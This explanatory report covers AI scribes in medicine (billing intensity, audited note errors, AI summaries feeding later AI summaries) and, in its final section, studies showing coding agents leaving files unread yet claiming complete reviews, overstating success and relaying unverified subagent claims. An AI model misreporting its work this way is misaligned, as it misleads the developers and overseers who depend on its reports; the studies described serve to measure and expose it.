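Insurers and providers may disagree less than their public statements suggest about whether scribes increase coding intensity. Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told the reporter Trang (2026) that investors, insurers and providers at a private meeting had all thought it "quite clear" that they do. They disagree about whether the new bills are accurate.

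Higher bills with AI scribes may be more accurate, because busy doctors leave things out of their notes. Dai and colleagues note that clinicians often omit longstanding conditions or understate how complex a decision was. They cite a cancer practice where recorded diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with an AI scribe. If the patients had the additional conditions and the doctors dealt with them, the earlier bills were too low.

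The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) attributes the trend to an older and sicker population, changes in coding rules and the movement of simpler cases out of hospitals. It cites a rise of about 5% in the hospital case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. But hospitals calculate this index from the diagnoses and procedures they code, so it would also rise if they coded the same patients more intensively.

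Trilliant Health also favors the innocent explanation, and argues that fraud would require a conspiracy among software makers or among doctors at unrelated health systems. But hospitals with the same financial incentives can buy similar software and make similar changes without consulting one another. Inflation does not require a dishonest doctor either. If a program suggests a borderline diagnosis a thousand times and tired clinicians accept most suggestions, the diagnosis will get into some notes.

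Hospitals have used alerts that remind doctors to add diagnoses since before AI scribes existed, though by 2007 experts advising the US health department had recommended that record software not prompt users to add documentation. Insurers also gain from extra diagnoses, because Medicare pays private plans more for sicker members. The American Hospital Association cites an official estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to those plans.

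Claims data can't settle the question, because a bill for a condition the doctor managed looks the same as a bill for one she barely mentioned. Scribes add new evidence by recording the visit. Dai and colleagues propose that auditors compare a random sample of recordings with the signed notes and the bills. That would show whether the extra diagnoses came up during the visit, although a recording would miss a silent examination or a doctor's review of test results beforehand.

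Even accurate notes could make care more expensive. If prices were set when doctors recorded only part of their work, insurers will pay more for the same care once software records all of it. Some participants in the Peterson Health Technology Institute's workshop therefore wanted to lower the price of each visit.

### How insurers have responded

Some insurers have started paying less for claims billed at the higher levels. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the original level. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often make these cuts without reading the record and reverse many of them on appeal. The UCSF study found no increase in denied claims among scribe users, but its data end in April 2025, before Cigna's change, and an insurer that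 lowers a claim's level still pays part of it rather than denying it.

Automatic cuts can also affect doctors who never used a scribe. The Peterson Health Technology Institute warns that small, rural and independent practices are less likely to have the new tools and could lose income without having gained any from them. An accurate level 5 note may not protect a doctor if the insurer doesn't read it. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies after doctors objected and state regulators scrutinized them, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict the use of AI to lower claims.

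## What changes when AI writes the clinical note?

An AI scribe drafts the note from a recording of the visit, so the doctor no longer needs to start from an old note. But the drafts have other errors, such as describing examinations that never happened. In an audit of three commercial scribes, 31% of notes had at least one verified error, and counting everything worth correcting would have raised the figure above 90%. Old text can also reappear, reworded, when AI tools summarize earlier notes. In an experiment with 300 hospital admissions, adding AI summaries to the record made later AI-written summaries slightly worse, while adding the same amount of copied text had little effect.

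### From the conversation to the signature

About 40% of general practitioners (GPs) in the UK have said they used an AI scribe, according to the Usher Institute's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*. The products differ but follow similar steps. In a University of Chicago pilot described in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, clinicians asked for the patient's consent and recorded the visit on their own devices. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model uses the transcript to draft a note. The scribe that Singapore General Hospital built, described in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, identifies the speaker and language of each word before OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the draft.

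The draft then goes to the clinician, who can edit it before signing. At Stanford, the software divides the draft into history, examination, results, and assessment and plan sections, which clinicians can place in their existing templates. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes another section containing an attestation that the clinician told the patient about the scribe and reviewed the text.

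An error can enter at every step. The examples below come from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three scribes, and *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026), a news report on cases that England's patient watchdog collected.

| Step | How an error can enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | The microphone misses a word, or the doctor examines the patient in silence | A patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy |
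| Conversation transcript | The software confuses similar words or speakers | Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an allergy drug |
| Draft | The model omits, invents or changes something | A heart tracing that staff still had to arrange became one they had already done |
| Edit | The clinician overlooks the mistake | A scribe dropped "null" from "null demyelination", and the patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found |
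| Signature | The clinician vouches for text she has not checked | Two scribes put physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, and a doctor who signed one would be confirming an impossible examination |

Fox and colleagues compared conversations with finished notes, so their study doesn't show at which step some of these errors arose. For instance, the software may have transcribed "Cetraben" correctly and the language model may then have changed it. But one of the three products, Scribe A, received a written transcript instead of audio, so its errors must have arisen in the drafting. In one visit, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately changed their mind and chose a wrist brace. Scribe A's note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

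Scribe A also had the fewest verified errors, at 0.45 per note, compared with 1.5 and 1.9 for the two products that worked from audio. Speech recognition errors could explain some of that gap, though the products differ in other ways.

### How many notes contain errors?

Fox and colleagues gave all three scribes the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the team wrote the other 40. Scribe A produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

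The audit itself relied on AI. A language model searched every note in 12 ways and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of those 5,898, and a third decided when they disagreed. This left 618 verified findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several searches could find the same mistake, so the 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

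The five largest groups account for more than half of the findings.

| Type of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and drugs | 111 | 33 | A note gave half the painkiller dose that the doctor had specified |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the advice |
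| Invented calendar date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became August 9, 2026, the day before the researchers ran the recording |
| Examination that did not happen | 42 | 10 | The note of a telephone call described a rash as if the doctor had seen it |

Unlike most copied plans, these statements were usually false when first written. The invented examinations resemble the template's "No leg swelling" in Mrs. Hale's note. Invented facts can also be dangerous. The patient whose note listed an invented aspirin allergy had chest pain, and a later doctor might believe the note and withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

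Some of the errors would be less likely in a hospital. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply the name and sex, and a scribe in a clinic would have the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

### Why published error rates vary so much

The 31.3% depends heavily on how strictly the reviewing models judged. Fox and colleagues had one of the models review 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, a second time with a different instruction. The model had accepted 9.3% of them when told to reject any error it could defensibly refute. It accepted 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of the 115 notes with at least one error was 27.8% under the full original procedure and 96.5% under the new instruction.

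Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which errors the models had accepted. A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 accepted errors, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 she saw. They also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be real, so the strict count probably leaves out many real mistakes. But the clinicians may have tended to agree with any error they were shown.

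The strict standard also affects which errors appear common. Omissions made up 23% of the verified findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits that Fox and colleagues cite. Whether a note should have included a fact is a matter of judgment, so a reviewer looking for reasons to reject a proposed omission will usually find one. The models accepted only 6.1% of the proposed omissions but 24.6% of the proposed fabrications. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, in which physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes.

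AI-written notes can have a low error rate per sentence but a much higher rate per note, so a vendor and a critic could quote very different figures for the same notes. Asgari and colleagues, who were affiliated with a scribe company, had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes and found that 1.47% contained invented information. If inventions occurred independently at that rate, a 25-sentence note would have a 31% chance of containing at least one.

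Fox and colleagues also have a commercial interest in their audit, because they build evaluation tools commercially. They published their instructions and findings so that others can check the work, but the products' terms of service prohibit them from republishing the scribes' notes.

### Are scribes less accurate than clinicians?

Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes to compare with the AI scribes' notes. Weiner and colleagues found at least one error in 90% of the clinician-written notes they compared with hidden recordings. The two teams counted different things, so their error rates don't show whether scribes are more accurate than clinicians.

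Direct comparisons of AI and human notes have given conflicting results. Reddy and colleagues, whose study Fox and colleagues summarize, ran five standardized cases through 11 AI scribes and had 18 people write notes on the same cases. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes were AI-written, scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes scored higher overall than clinicians' notes on the same 18 appointments, mostly because they were more thorough and better organized. The AI notes scored slightly lower on accuracy, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83, a difference of only three points in total across the 18 pairs.

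Morey and colleagues compared notes written by AI with notes written by human scribes in 710 emergency department visits. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that the AI notes were similar in quality to the human ones for adults but worse for children.

Many such studies use versions of the PDQI-9 rating scale, and its scores can depend more on the rater than on the note. When Walker and colleagues had 220 emergency notes rated twice, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.07. A difference of two or three points on this scale is therefore weak evidence that one way of writing notes is better.

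Official bodies have reported problems but not a comparative error rate. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests in which AI scribes recommended by the province wrote up two simulated consultations. All 20 products had accuracy problems, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Two consultations are too few to show how often a product makes errors.

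Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories that people volunteered. One person, a health professional, noticed a misdiagnosis in an AI summary and had it corrected. Another said a letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. People with strong feelings are more likely to send in a story, so the 44 stories can't show how common either experience is. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians.

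### Do clinicians catch the mistakes?

Regulators rely on the clinician to correct the draft. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and Fox and colleagues point out that this exemption depends on the review. Patients value the review too. In Healthwatch's poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the text.

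There is little evidence on how well clinicians review AI-drafted notes. In one clinic pilot, clinicians reported that 84% of notes needed changes to less than a quarter of the text. They might have edited lightly because the drafts were good, or because they were busy and skimmed them. A serious error may also need only a small edit, since restoring the word "null" would have corrected the demyelination result.

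Morey and colleagues found that emergency physicians added more text of their own with an AI scribe than with a human one, and spent more time in the notes section of the record. The extra text could be corrections, or information that a human scribe would have collected without help.

The best trial of AI scribes so far measured time more closely than accuracy. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes for two months. Relative to the control group, time spent in notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX result could have been chance. Physicians used their scribe in only about 30% of visits, so these averages probably understate the time saved when they did use it.

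On a five-point scale of how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, physicians averaged 2.7 in the DAX group and 2.8 in the Nabla group, both close to "occasionally". There was one mild adverse event. But Lukac and colleagues did not audit the notes, and a survey misses the errors that matter most here, because physicians can't report mistakes they failed to notice.

Fox and colleagues propose giving clinicians notes with known errors and counting how many errors they correct when reading at a realistic speed. They expect clinicians to miss false details that are plausible, such as an exact date, more often than odd ones. Software could help with some of the checking. In a companion study, AI reviewers distinguished notes with added or altered content from clean ones fairly well, but did little better than chance when a fact was missing.

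### Are the notes longer?

AI scribes have been linked to both longer and shorter notes. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarizes a quality improvement study that linked scribes to modestly shorter writing time and longer notes. At Stanford, emergency notes were about 690 characters shorter with a scribe. The review of emergency scribes suggests that shorter notes could mean better efficiency or that the software left out something clinically relevant.

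Whether an AI scribe makes notes longer or shorter may depend on how the doctor wrote them before. A doctor who used to copy forward two pages may get a shorter note, while one who used to type three lines may get a full account of the conversation. The earlier finding of less copied-forward text in emergency notes fits the first case.

Length alone does not show whether a scribe adds to note bloat. A longer note might include a symptom that the doctor would have forgotten to write down, and such details can raise the bill. It might also include small talk, or a fact already in ten other notes.

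### How copying can come back

An AI scribe that works only from today's conversation cannot copy text from last month's note, but it will also miss anything nobody mentions. For example, a patient's penicillin allergy might not come up on the third day of a hospital stay, so hospitals have a good reason to combine the scribe's draft with older information.

AI-written text can go into an ordinary template, as at Stanford, where clinicians can use the AI sections alongside their other documentation tools. A note could then have a history newly written by AI above a medication list that the doctor copied forward.

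An AI scribe that can read earlier notes may also carry outdated information into a new one. Suppose Mr. Reed comes back about his ankle, and the scribe can see the note from his last checkup. That note lists 500 mg of metformin twice a day for his diabetes, but a specialist has since doubled the dose. Even if nobody mentions diabetes during the visit, the draft might include "Type 2 diabetes, stable on metformin 500 mg twice daily".

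This is a temporal error, like an outdated dose in a copied note. But it may be harder to notice, because the wording is new and the rest of the note describes that day's conversation. A reader could easily assume the doctor had asked about the drug.

Access to the record could also prevent errors, such as the invented names in the audit. Whether it helps overall depends partly on what a scribe does when the record and the conversation disagree. Fox and colleagues could not test this, because none of their scribes had access to a record.

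### Two kinds of repetition in AI-generated text

*How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, from June 2026, distinguishes between text that software copies from its source and text that a model generates repeatedly. The material came from a system that extracted facts, questions and recommendations from 167,034 published patient histories, mainly to produce training data for other models. It contained no scribe notes and came to 2.51 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

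| Kind of text | Share of output |
|---|---|
| Copied from the patient's history | 67.5% |
| Generated wording that repeats earlier output | 11.9% |
| Unique text | 10.9% |
| Labels and other structural text | 9.7% |

The copied text resembles copy-forward. The system attached source text to each fact it extracted, so each history appeared an average of 42.8 times in the output for a single patient. The simple solution is to store the history once and have every item refer to it, which would lose no information.

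The repeated wording is more like a template. The model gave the same recommendations and descriptions of risk for different patients, and 70.6% of the text in the recommendations was duplicated. Deleting the duplicates with a program would also remove the information that a recommendation applied to a particular patient. The wording alone doesn't show whether two patients needed the same advice or the model was repeating a stock phrase, and readers of cloned notes face the same uncertainty.

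The system also wrote one summary per patient, and almost none of that text counted as repetition. But the main analysis compared whole strings of text, so two summaries that shared many stock sentences would count as different if a single word differed. A summary also restates facts already in the patient's history, even if its wording is original.

### What happens when AI reads AI summaries?

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether AI summaries in a record affect a model that reads it later. They used the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, an older American database of intensive care patients. For each admission, a model read all the notes in order and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. The researchers compared this with what the patient's clinicians had written.

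They then added redundant notes to each record and repeated the task. Some of the notes were AI summaries of everything in the original record up to that point. Some were text copied from earlier notes, either from problem lists and plans or from random passages. Others were generic template text with no facts about the patient. All the additions to a given record had the same length and went in the same places.

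The added text made up between 5% and 50% of the final record. For a 6,000-word record, reaching 25% meant adding 2,000 words, or ten notes of about 200 words each. Reaching 50% meant adding 6,000 words, or 30 such notes.

The table compares the effects of AI summaries and copied problem lists and plans for the main reading model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B. ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording of the new summary follows the clinicians' version. A claim counts as supported if the clinicians' version contains it.

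| AI summaries compared with copied text | 10% added | 25% added | 50% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, percentage points | −0.35 | −0.66 | −0.93 |
| Supported claims, percentage points | −1.2 | −3.7 | −3.5 |
| Contradicted claims, percentage points | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Number of claims per summary | +2.0 | +4.1 | +5.4 |
| Accuracy on a five-point scale, rated by another model | +0.11 | −0.11 | −0.37 |

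The differences in ROUGE-L, supported claims and number of claims were statistically significant at all three levels, but the differences in accuracy and contradicted claims were significant only at 50%. Summaries based on records with copied or template text remained close to those based on the original records.

Liu and colleagues call the effect modest. It was about half the size of the variation between repeated summaries of the same record, so nobody could detect it in a single summary. But it was consistent across all seven reading models, with ROUGE-L falling by 0.66 to 1.13 points when AI summaries made up a quarter of the record. ROUGE-L also fell when a different model wrote the added summaries, and models did about as badly with their own summaries as with another model's.

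"Worse" here mostly means longer and less selective. The reading models included more facts that the clinicians had left out, which count as unsupported even if they are true. Claims that contradicted the clinicians' version hardly increased. One likely reason for the extra facts is that the instructions for the added summaries called for plenty of supporting detail, and the reading model then treated those details as important, which made its own output longer too.

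### Is AI authorship the problem?

The reading models might have reacted to the style of AI writing instead of its content. To test this, the researchers had the summarizing model reword each copied passage without changing the facts. Rewording changed ROUGE-L by only −0.07, −0.07 and 0.00 points relative to the copied originals at the three levels in the table. The AI summaries scored 0.28, 0.59 and 0.92 points lower than the reworded passages.

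The difference therefore came from the content of the summaries. The researchers did not include summaries written by people, so we can't conclude from this result that AI chooses content badly. A resident who followed the same instructions and included as much supporting detail might have had the same effect.

The finding that copied text was harmless is also limited, because all these measures are averages over a whole summary and could easily miss one outdated drug dose that the model took from a copied plan. The researchers' second test showed how easily such measures can miss a single error.

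### How an unconfirmed diagnosis spreads

Doctors often mention a disease to rule it out. If a patient keeps asking whether a cancer has returned, the doctor might write that this is unlikely, and an AI tool might then record a return of the cancer as a possibility the doctor is considering. Liu and colleagues call this a diagnostic overcall.

To imitate it, they chose a diagnosis that did not appear in the patient's record. The summarizing model reworded a passage from one of the notes, then wrote a second version that mentioned the diagnosis as possible but unconfirmed. The two records were otherwise identical, so any difference between their summaries beyond random variation probably came from the inserted diagnosis.

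Some of the inserted diagnoses were related to the patient's main illness, meaning at least twice as common in patients with that illness as in patients overall. Others were unrelated, meaning less than half as common. The related diagnoses reappeared in 24.6% of the main reading model's summaries and the unrelated ones in 16.1%, although the difference could have been due to chance. The models almost always kept the uncertainty, and none presented the diagnosis as confirmed in more than 0.6% of summaries.

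Overall quality scores barely changed. Only two of the 70 comparisons across models and measures showed a statistically significant difference, and both differences were tiny. A hospital that monitored only average scores would have missed the inserted diagnoses.

The rates for five other models ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. The models that wrote the most accurate summaries of the original records repeated the inserted diagnoses most often, and the least accurate model repeated them least. A careful reader should include a diagnosis that the notes describe as possible, so a model that reads more accurately might more often pass on a mistake that is already in the record.

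The length of the insertion probably also mattered. When a second model wrote the insertions, the main reading model repeated only 10.2% of the related diagnoses and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. The second model typically added five or six words, compared with 16 for the first. Insertions of similar length spread at similar rates.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair came from the altered record. He agreed with the automatic scoring in 22 pairs, but thought that only 14 of the 24 insertions were unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 had reappeared in a summary, and he judged that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of pairs with and without a repeated diagnosis, so seven out of 14 does not estimate how often summaries repeat an inserted diagnosis.

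The insertions were also artificial. About 95% of them used the diagnosis's exact title from a billing code list, which is not how doctors usually write, so real overcalls may be easier or harder to notice. The records date from before language models wrote notes, so they don't contain the mixture of human and AI text found in today's hospitals. All the models tested were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the strongest commercial models might behave differently.

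The experiment also covered only one round of AI writing. The added summaries drew on the original notes, not on one another. In a working hospital, a new summary would often draw on the previous one as well.

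## Do AI agents' reports match the work they did?

AI agents often claim in their reports to have done more than they did. When researchers gave twelve models long file reviews, agents left at least one file unread in about two-thirds of runs, and they hid this in four-fifths of their reports on those runs. In a sample of reports from real programming projects, 37% had at least one claim that the record of the work contradicted or did not support. OpenAI and Anthropic have published much lower rates of false reporting for some newer models, but those figures come from the companies' own tests.

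### Checking a report claim by claim

A reviewer checks a work report by splitting it into statements that could be true or false, then looking for the part of the transcript that bears on each one. Suppose an online shop is charging some customers tax twice. Its developer asks an agent to fix the bug and check the tax settings for the 12 countries where the shop sells. Each country's settings are in a separate file.

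| Claim in the agent's report | What the transcript contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I fixed the double charge" | A change to the faulty line, then a test purchase with the right tax | Supported |
| "All tests pass" | Passing tests for the checkout page, and no run of the shop's other tests | Goes beyond the record |
| "I checked the settings for all 12 countries" | The contents of nine files | Contradicted |
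| "Last week's update caused the bug" | Nothing about the update | Unsupported |
| "The new version is live" | A command to publish it, with the output missing | Undecided |

Yang and colleagues apply similar rules to real reports. They accept a claim only if the records support it for the conditions and program version it refers to. They mark a claim unfaithful if it contradicts the records or clearly goes beyond what the records show. They don't mark a claim unfaithful merely because a test is absent, and they leave it undecided when evidence is missing.

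The version matters because an agent keeps changing the program. A test purchase made before the agent's last edit doesn't show that the final program works, and a report that cites it contains something close to a temporal error.

### Success, truth and disclosure

Whether an agent completed a task is a separate question from whether it reported on the task truthfully. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, separate the two with two yes-or-no judgments. *E* is 1 if the transcript supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and 0 otherwise. *R* is 1 if the agent claims or strongly implies in its report that it completed the task, and 0 otherwise. The report is faithful if *E* = *R* and unfaithful if *E* < *R*.

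If an agent fails and admits it, its report is as faithful as one from an agent that succeeds. An agent that cannot open a file and uses another source can also report faithfully if it discloses the substitution.

These judgments cover the task as a whole, so they miss false details. For example, the shop's agent could fix the bug and check all 12 files but still report the wrong cause. The judgments also don't distinguish a false claim from a misleading omission. Disclosure therefore needs a separate judgment, as three possible reports on the tax settings show.

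| Report after the agent has read nine of the 12 files | Task complete? | Statement true? | Gap disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I checked nine of the 12 countries and found no errors" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "I found no errors in the tax settings" | No | Yes | No |
| "I checked all 12 countries and found no errors" | No | No | No |

A developer who reads the second report will probably assume that the agent checked every country, just as if she had read the third.

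### Twelve models on five long reviews

Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents write each kind of report. In each of the five tasks in their test suite, OverclaimBench, they ask an agent to review a large folder and write a one-page brief. The folders hold a billing service that needs a security audit (100 files), the settings of a company's computing infrastructure (100 files), a payments service that may or may not be ready for release (221 files), 240 mathematical proofs, and 519 planning documents from a software team.

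The reviews are long, but the agents can complete them. The largest folder would fill about three-quarters of the smallest text limit among the commercial models, and each other folder would fill about a quarter or less. Each agent was asked to report how it had scoped its review, and nothing in the instructions pressured it to finish or encouraged it to hide anything. Eight commercial models ran in their makers' own coding software, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for the three software reviews that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

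The test for whether an agent had looked at a file was lenient. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as "touched" if a tool result had shown the agent at least one line that appears in no other file. Opening the file or running a search that returned one such line was enough, but seeing the file's name was not. Reading only part of a touched file never counted against the agent. A language model then received the agent's report and the list of untouched files, and judged whether the agent had disclosed that it hadn't looked at them.

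| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Agent left files out and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Agent left files out and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Agent left files out and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

In all, agents left files unread in 774 runs (67.9%), and 622 of the reports from those runs (80.4%) were misleading because they either didn't mention the unread files or made a false claim.

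The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews and falsely called the other 36 complete. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in only eight of its 82 incomplete reviews but did not mention the gap in 54. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest overall rate of misleading reports, at 75 of 78 incomplete reviews.

A file counted as touched if an agent read even one line of it, so the results understate how much the agents skipped. Only 19.3% of runs read every distinctive line. Even among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of those lines. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, and the false claims did not come mostly from agents that had missed only a file or two.

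These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behavior. They refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models. An experienced developer might consider a selective review enough to find a program's main risks, but that would not justify an agent's claim to have read every file.

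### What the agents missed

Each folder contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off, or a backup job that reported success while failing. The researchers could therefore see whether an incomplete review had left the user unaware of a defect.

| Outcome | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 32.4% (342 of 1,055) |
| Agent left files out and did not mention it | 42.0% (273 of 650) |
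| Agent left files out and claimed a complete review | 58.2% (720 of 1,237) |
| Agent left files out and admitted it | 76.8% (367 of 478) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. They missed more because they had left material unread, not because of how they worded the report. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them, and 1.8% of the time when some or all of it had not.

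Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where defects were hard to spot. But their users knew that someone still had to check the remaining files. A user told that the review was complete has no reason to check, much as "moves all extremities" gave the paralyzed man's doctors a reason not to examine his legs.

### Does sharing the work help?

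An agent can hand parts of a job to subagents, which send back their findings. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade subagents. The counts of misleading and honest reports below are calculated from their published percentages.

| | Subagents forbidden (600 runs) | Subagents required (600 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
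| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete reviews with the gap admitted | 66 (19.3%) | 12 (6.2%) |

Requiring the main agent to use subagents cut the number of misleading reports by a third, because more reviews were complete. But when a gap remained, the main agent hardly ever disclosed it. Delegation may have completed the reviews in which an agent working alone would have admitted a gap, leaving incomplete those in which it would have been less likely to admit one.

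Another possible reason is that the main agent may know the subagents' work only from what they send back. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A supervising doctor who agrees with a resident's plan as written also risks passing on claims they haven't verified.

### Reports from real projects

Yang and colleagues studied reports that developers had received during their own work, using SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. They randomly sampled 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could, for a total of 435. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result.

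Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Most claims were accurate, though. They reached a definite verdict on 2,356 claims in 409 of the reports, nearly six per report, so a report could be mostly correct and still count among the 162.

The 37% may not hold for coding agents in general. The developers were early adopters who chose to log their sessions and publish the logs alongside public code, and companies' private projects may differ. Sessions that developers abandoned may have left no log, so the worst failures could be missing. The researchers also included reports with undecided claims in the total, which would tend to lower the percentage.

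### What kinds of claims are false?

The categories come from a different set of cases, in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Yang and colleagues took these cases from an earlier study by Tang and colleagues of problems that developers raised in 20,574 coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of those problems. Yang and colleagues could classify 339 of the disputed claims.

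| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", although two of the page's controls still worked the old way |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | A count of 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | One audio component named as the cause of silence, although no test had isolated it |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the previous version |

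The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong in two categories.

Overstated claims of success usually had some basis in fact. In 110 of these claims, the agent had done part of the work and called it complete. In 71, the program did not behave as promised under some condition the promise covered. In 56, the agent had treated a small step as proof of a larger result. For instance, one agent tested a plugin's startup against a stand-in for the real program. The startup took 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

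Every case began with a developer's complaint, so the shares depend on what developers notice. They are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a wrong explanation for a successful repair. Overstated success therefore probably makes up a smaller share of all false claims than of the false claims in these cases.

### "Done"

One case involved a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting. A contributor had prepared the changes in his own copy of the project, and they conflicted with the main version. The agent merged the two versions and ran 225 tests, all of which passed. It then uploaded the result and reported "Done".

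The agent had uploaded the merged version to the main project, but the pull request was linked to the contributor's copy. The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent tried again under a different branch name, which changed nothing, and eventually found its mistake. It then uploaded the merged version to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

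The merge, the tests and the upload were all genuine, but the report falsely claimed that the user now had what he had asked for. A reviewer who checked only whether the code worked would have found 225 passing tests and no sign of a problem.

### What a false report costs

Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases, each of which could involve several disputed claims, until the developer and agent stopped dealing with the problem. On average, a case took 4.3 further messages from the developer, 35 tool calls and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages, 19 tool calls and 5.6 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes.

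These figures are only a rough measure of the extra work that inaccurate reports cause. They leave out the time a developer spent reading, testing and thinking between messages, and they include the time the agent spent finishing or repairing the work, much of which would have been necessary even after an honest report. In the pull request case, an honest report would have saved the user from having to discover the problem, but the agent would still have needed to upload the changes to the right place.

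Users were also unhappier in these exchanges. A language model, whose labels the researchers reviewed, classed 40.3% of the users' messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.9% in other SWE-chat sessions. Without each user's first complaint, the share was still 30.7%. Some of this annoyance was surely about software that didn't work, which the researchers did not control for in the comparison.

### Figures from the companies that make the models

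In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than those in OverclaimBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes a test that counts misleading statements in final reports on coding tasks, including false claims to have completed or verified something. The older GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements at four times Astra's rate. In another test, the task normally required a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did.

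OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they tend to produce dishonest answers, and it left out the standing instructions that its products use to discourage them. The ratios are therefore more useful as evidence that Astra improved than as an estimate of how often its users will receive a false report.

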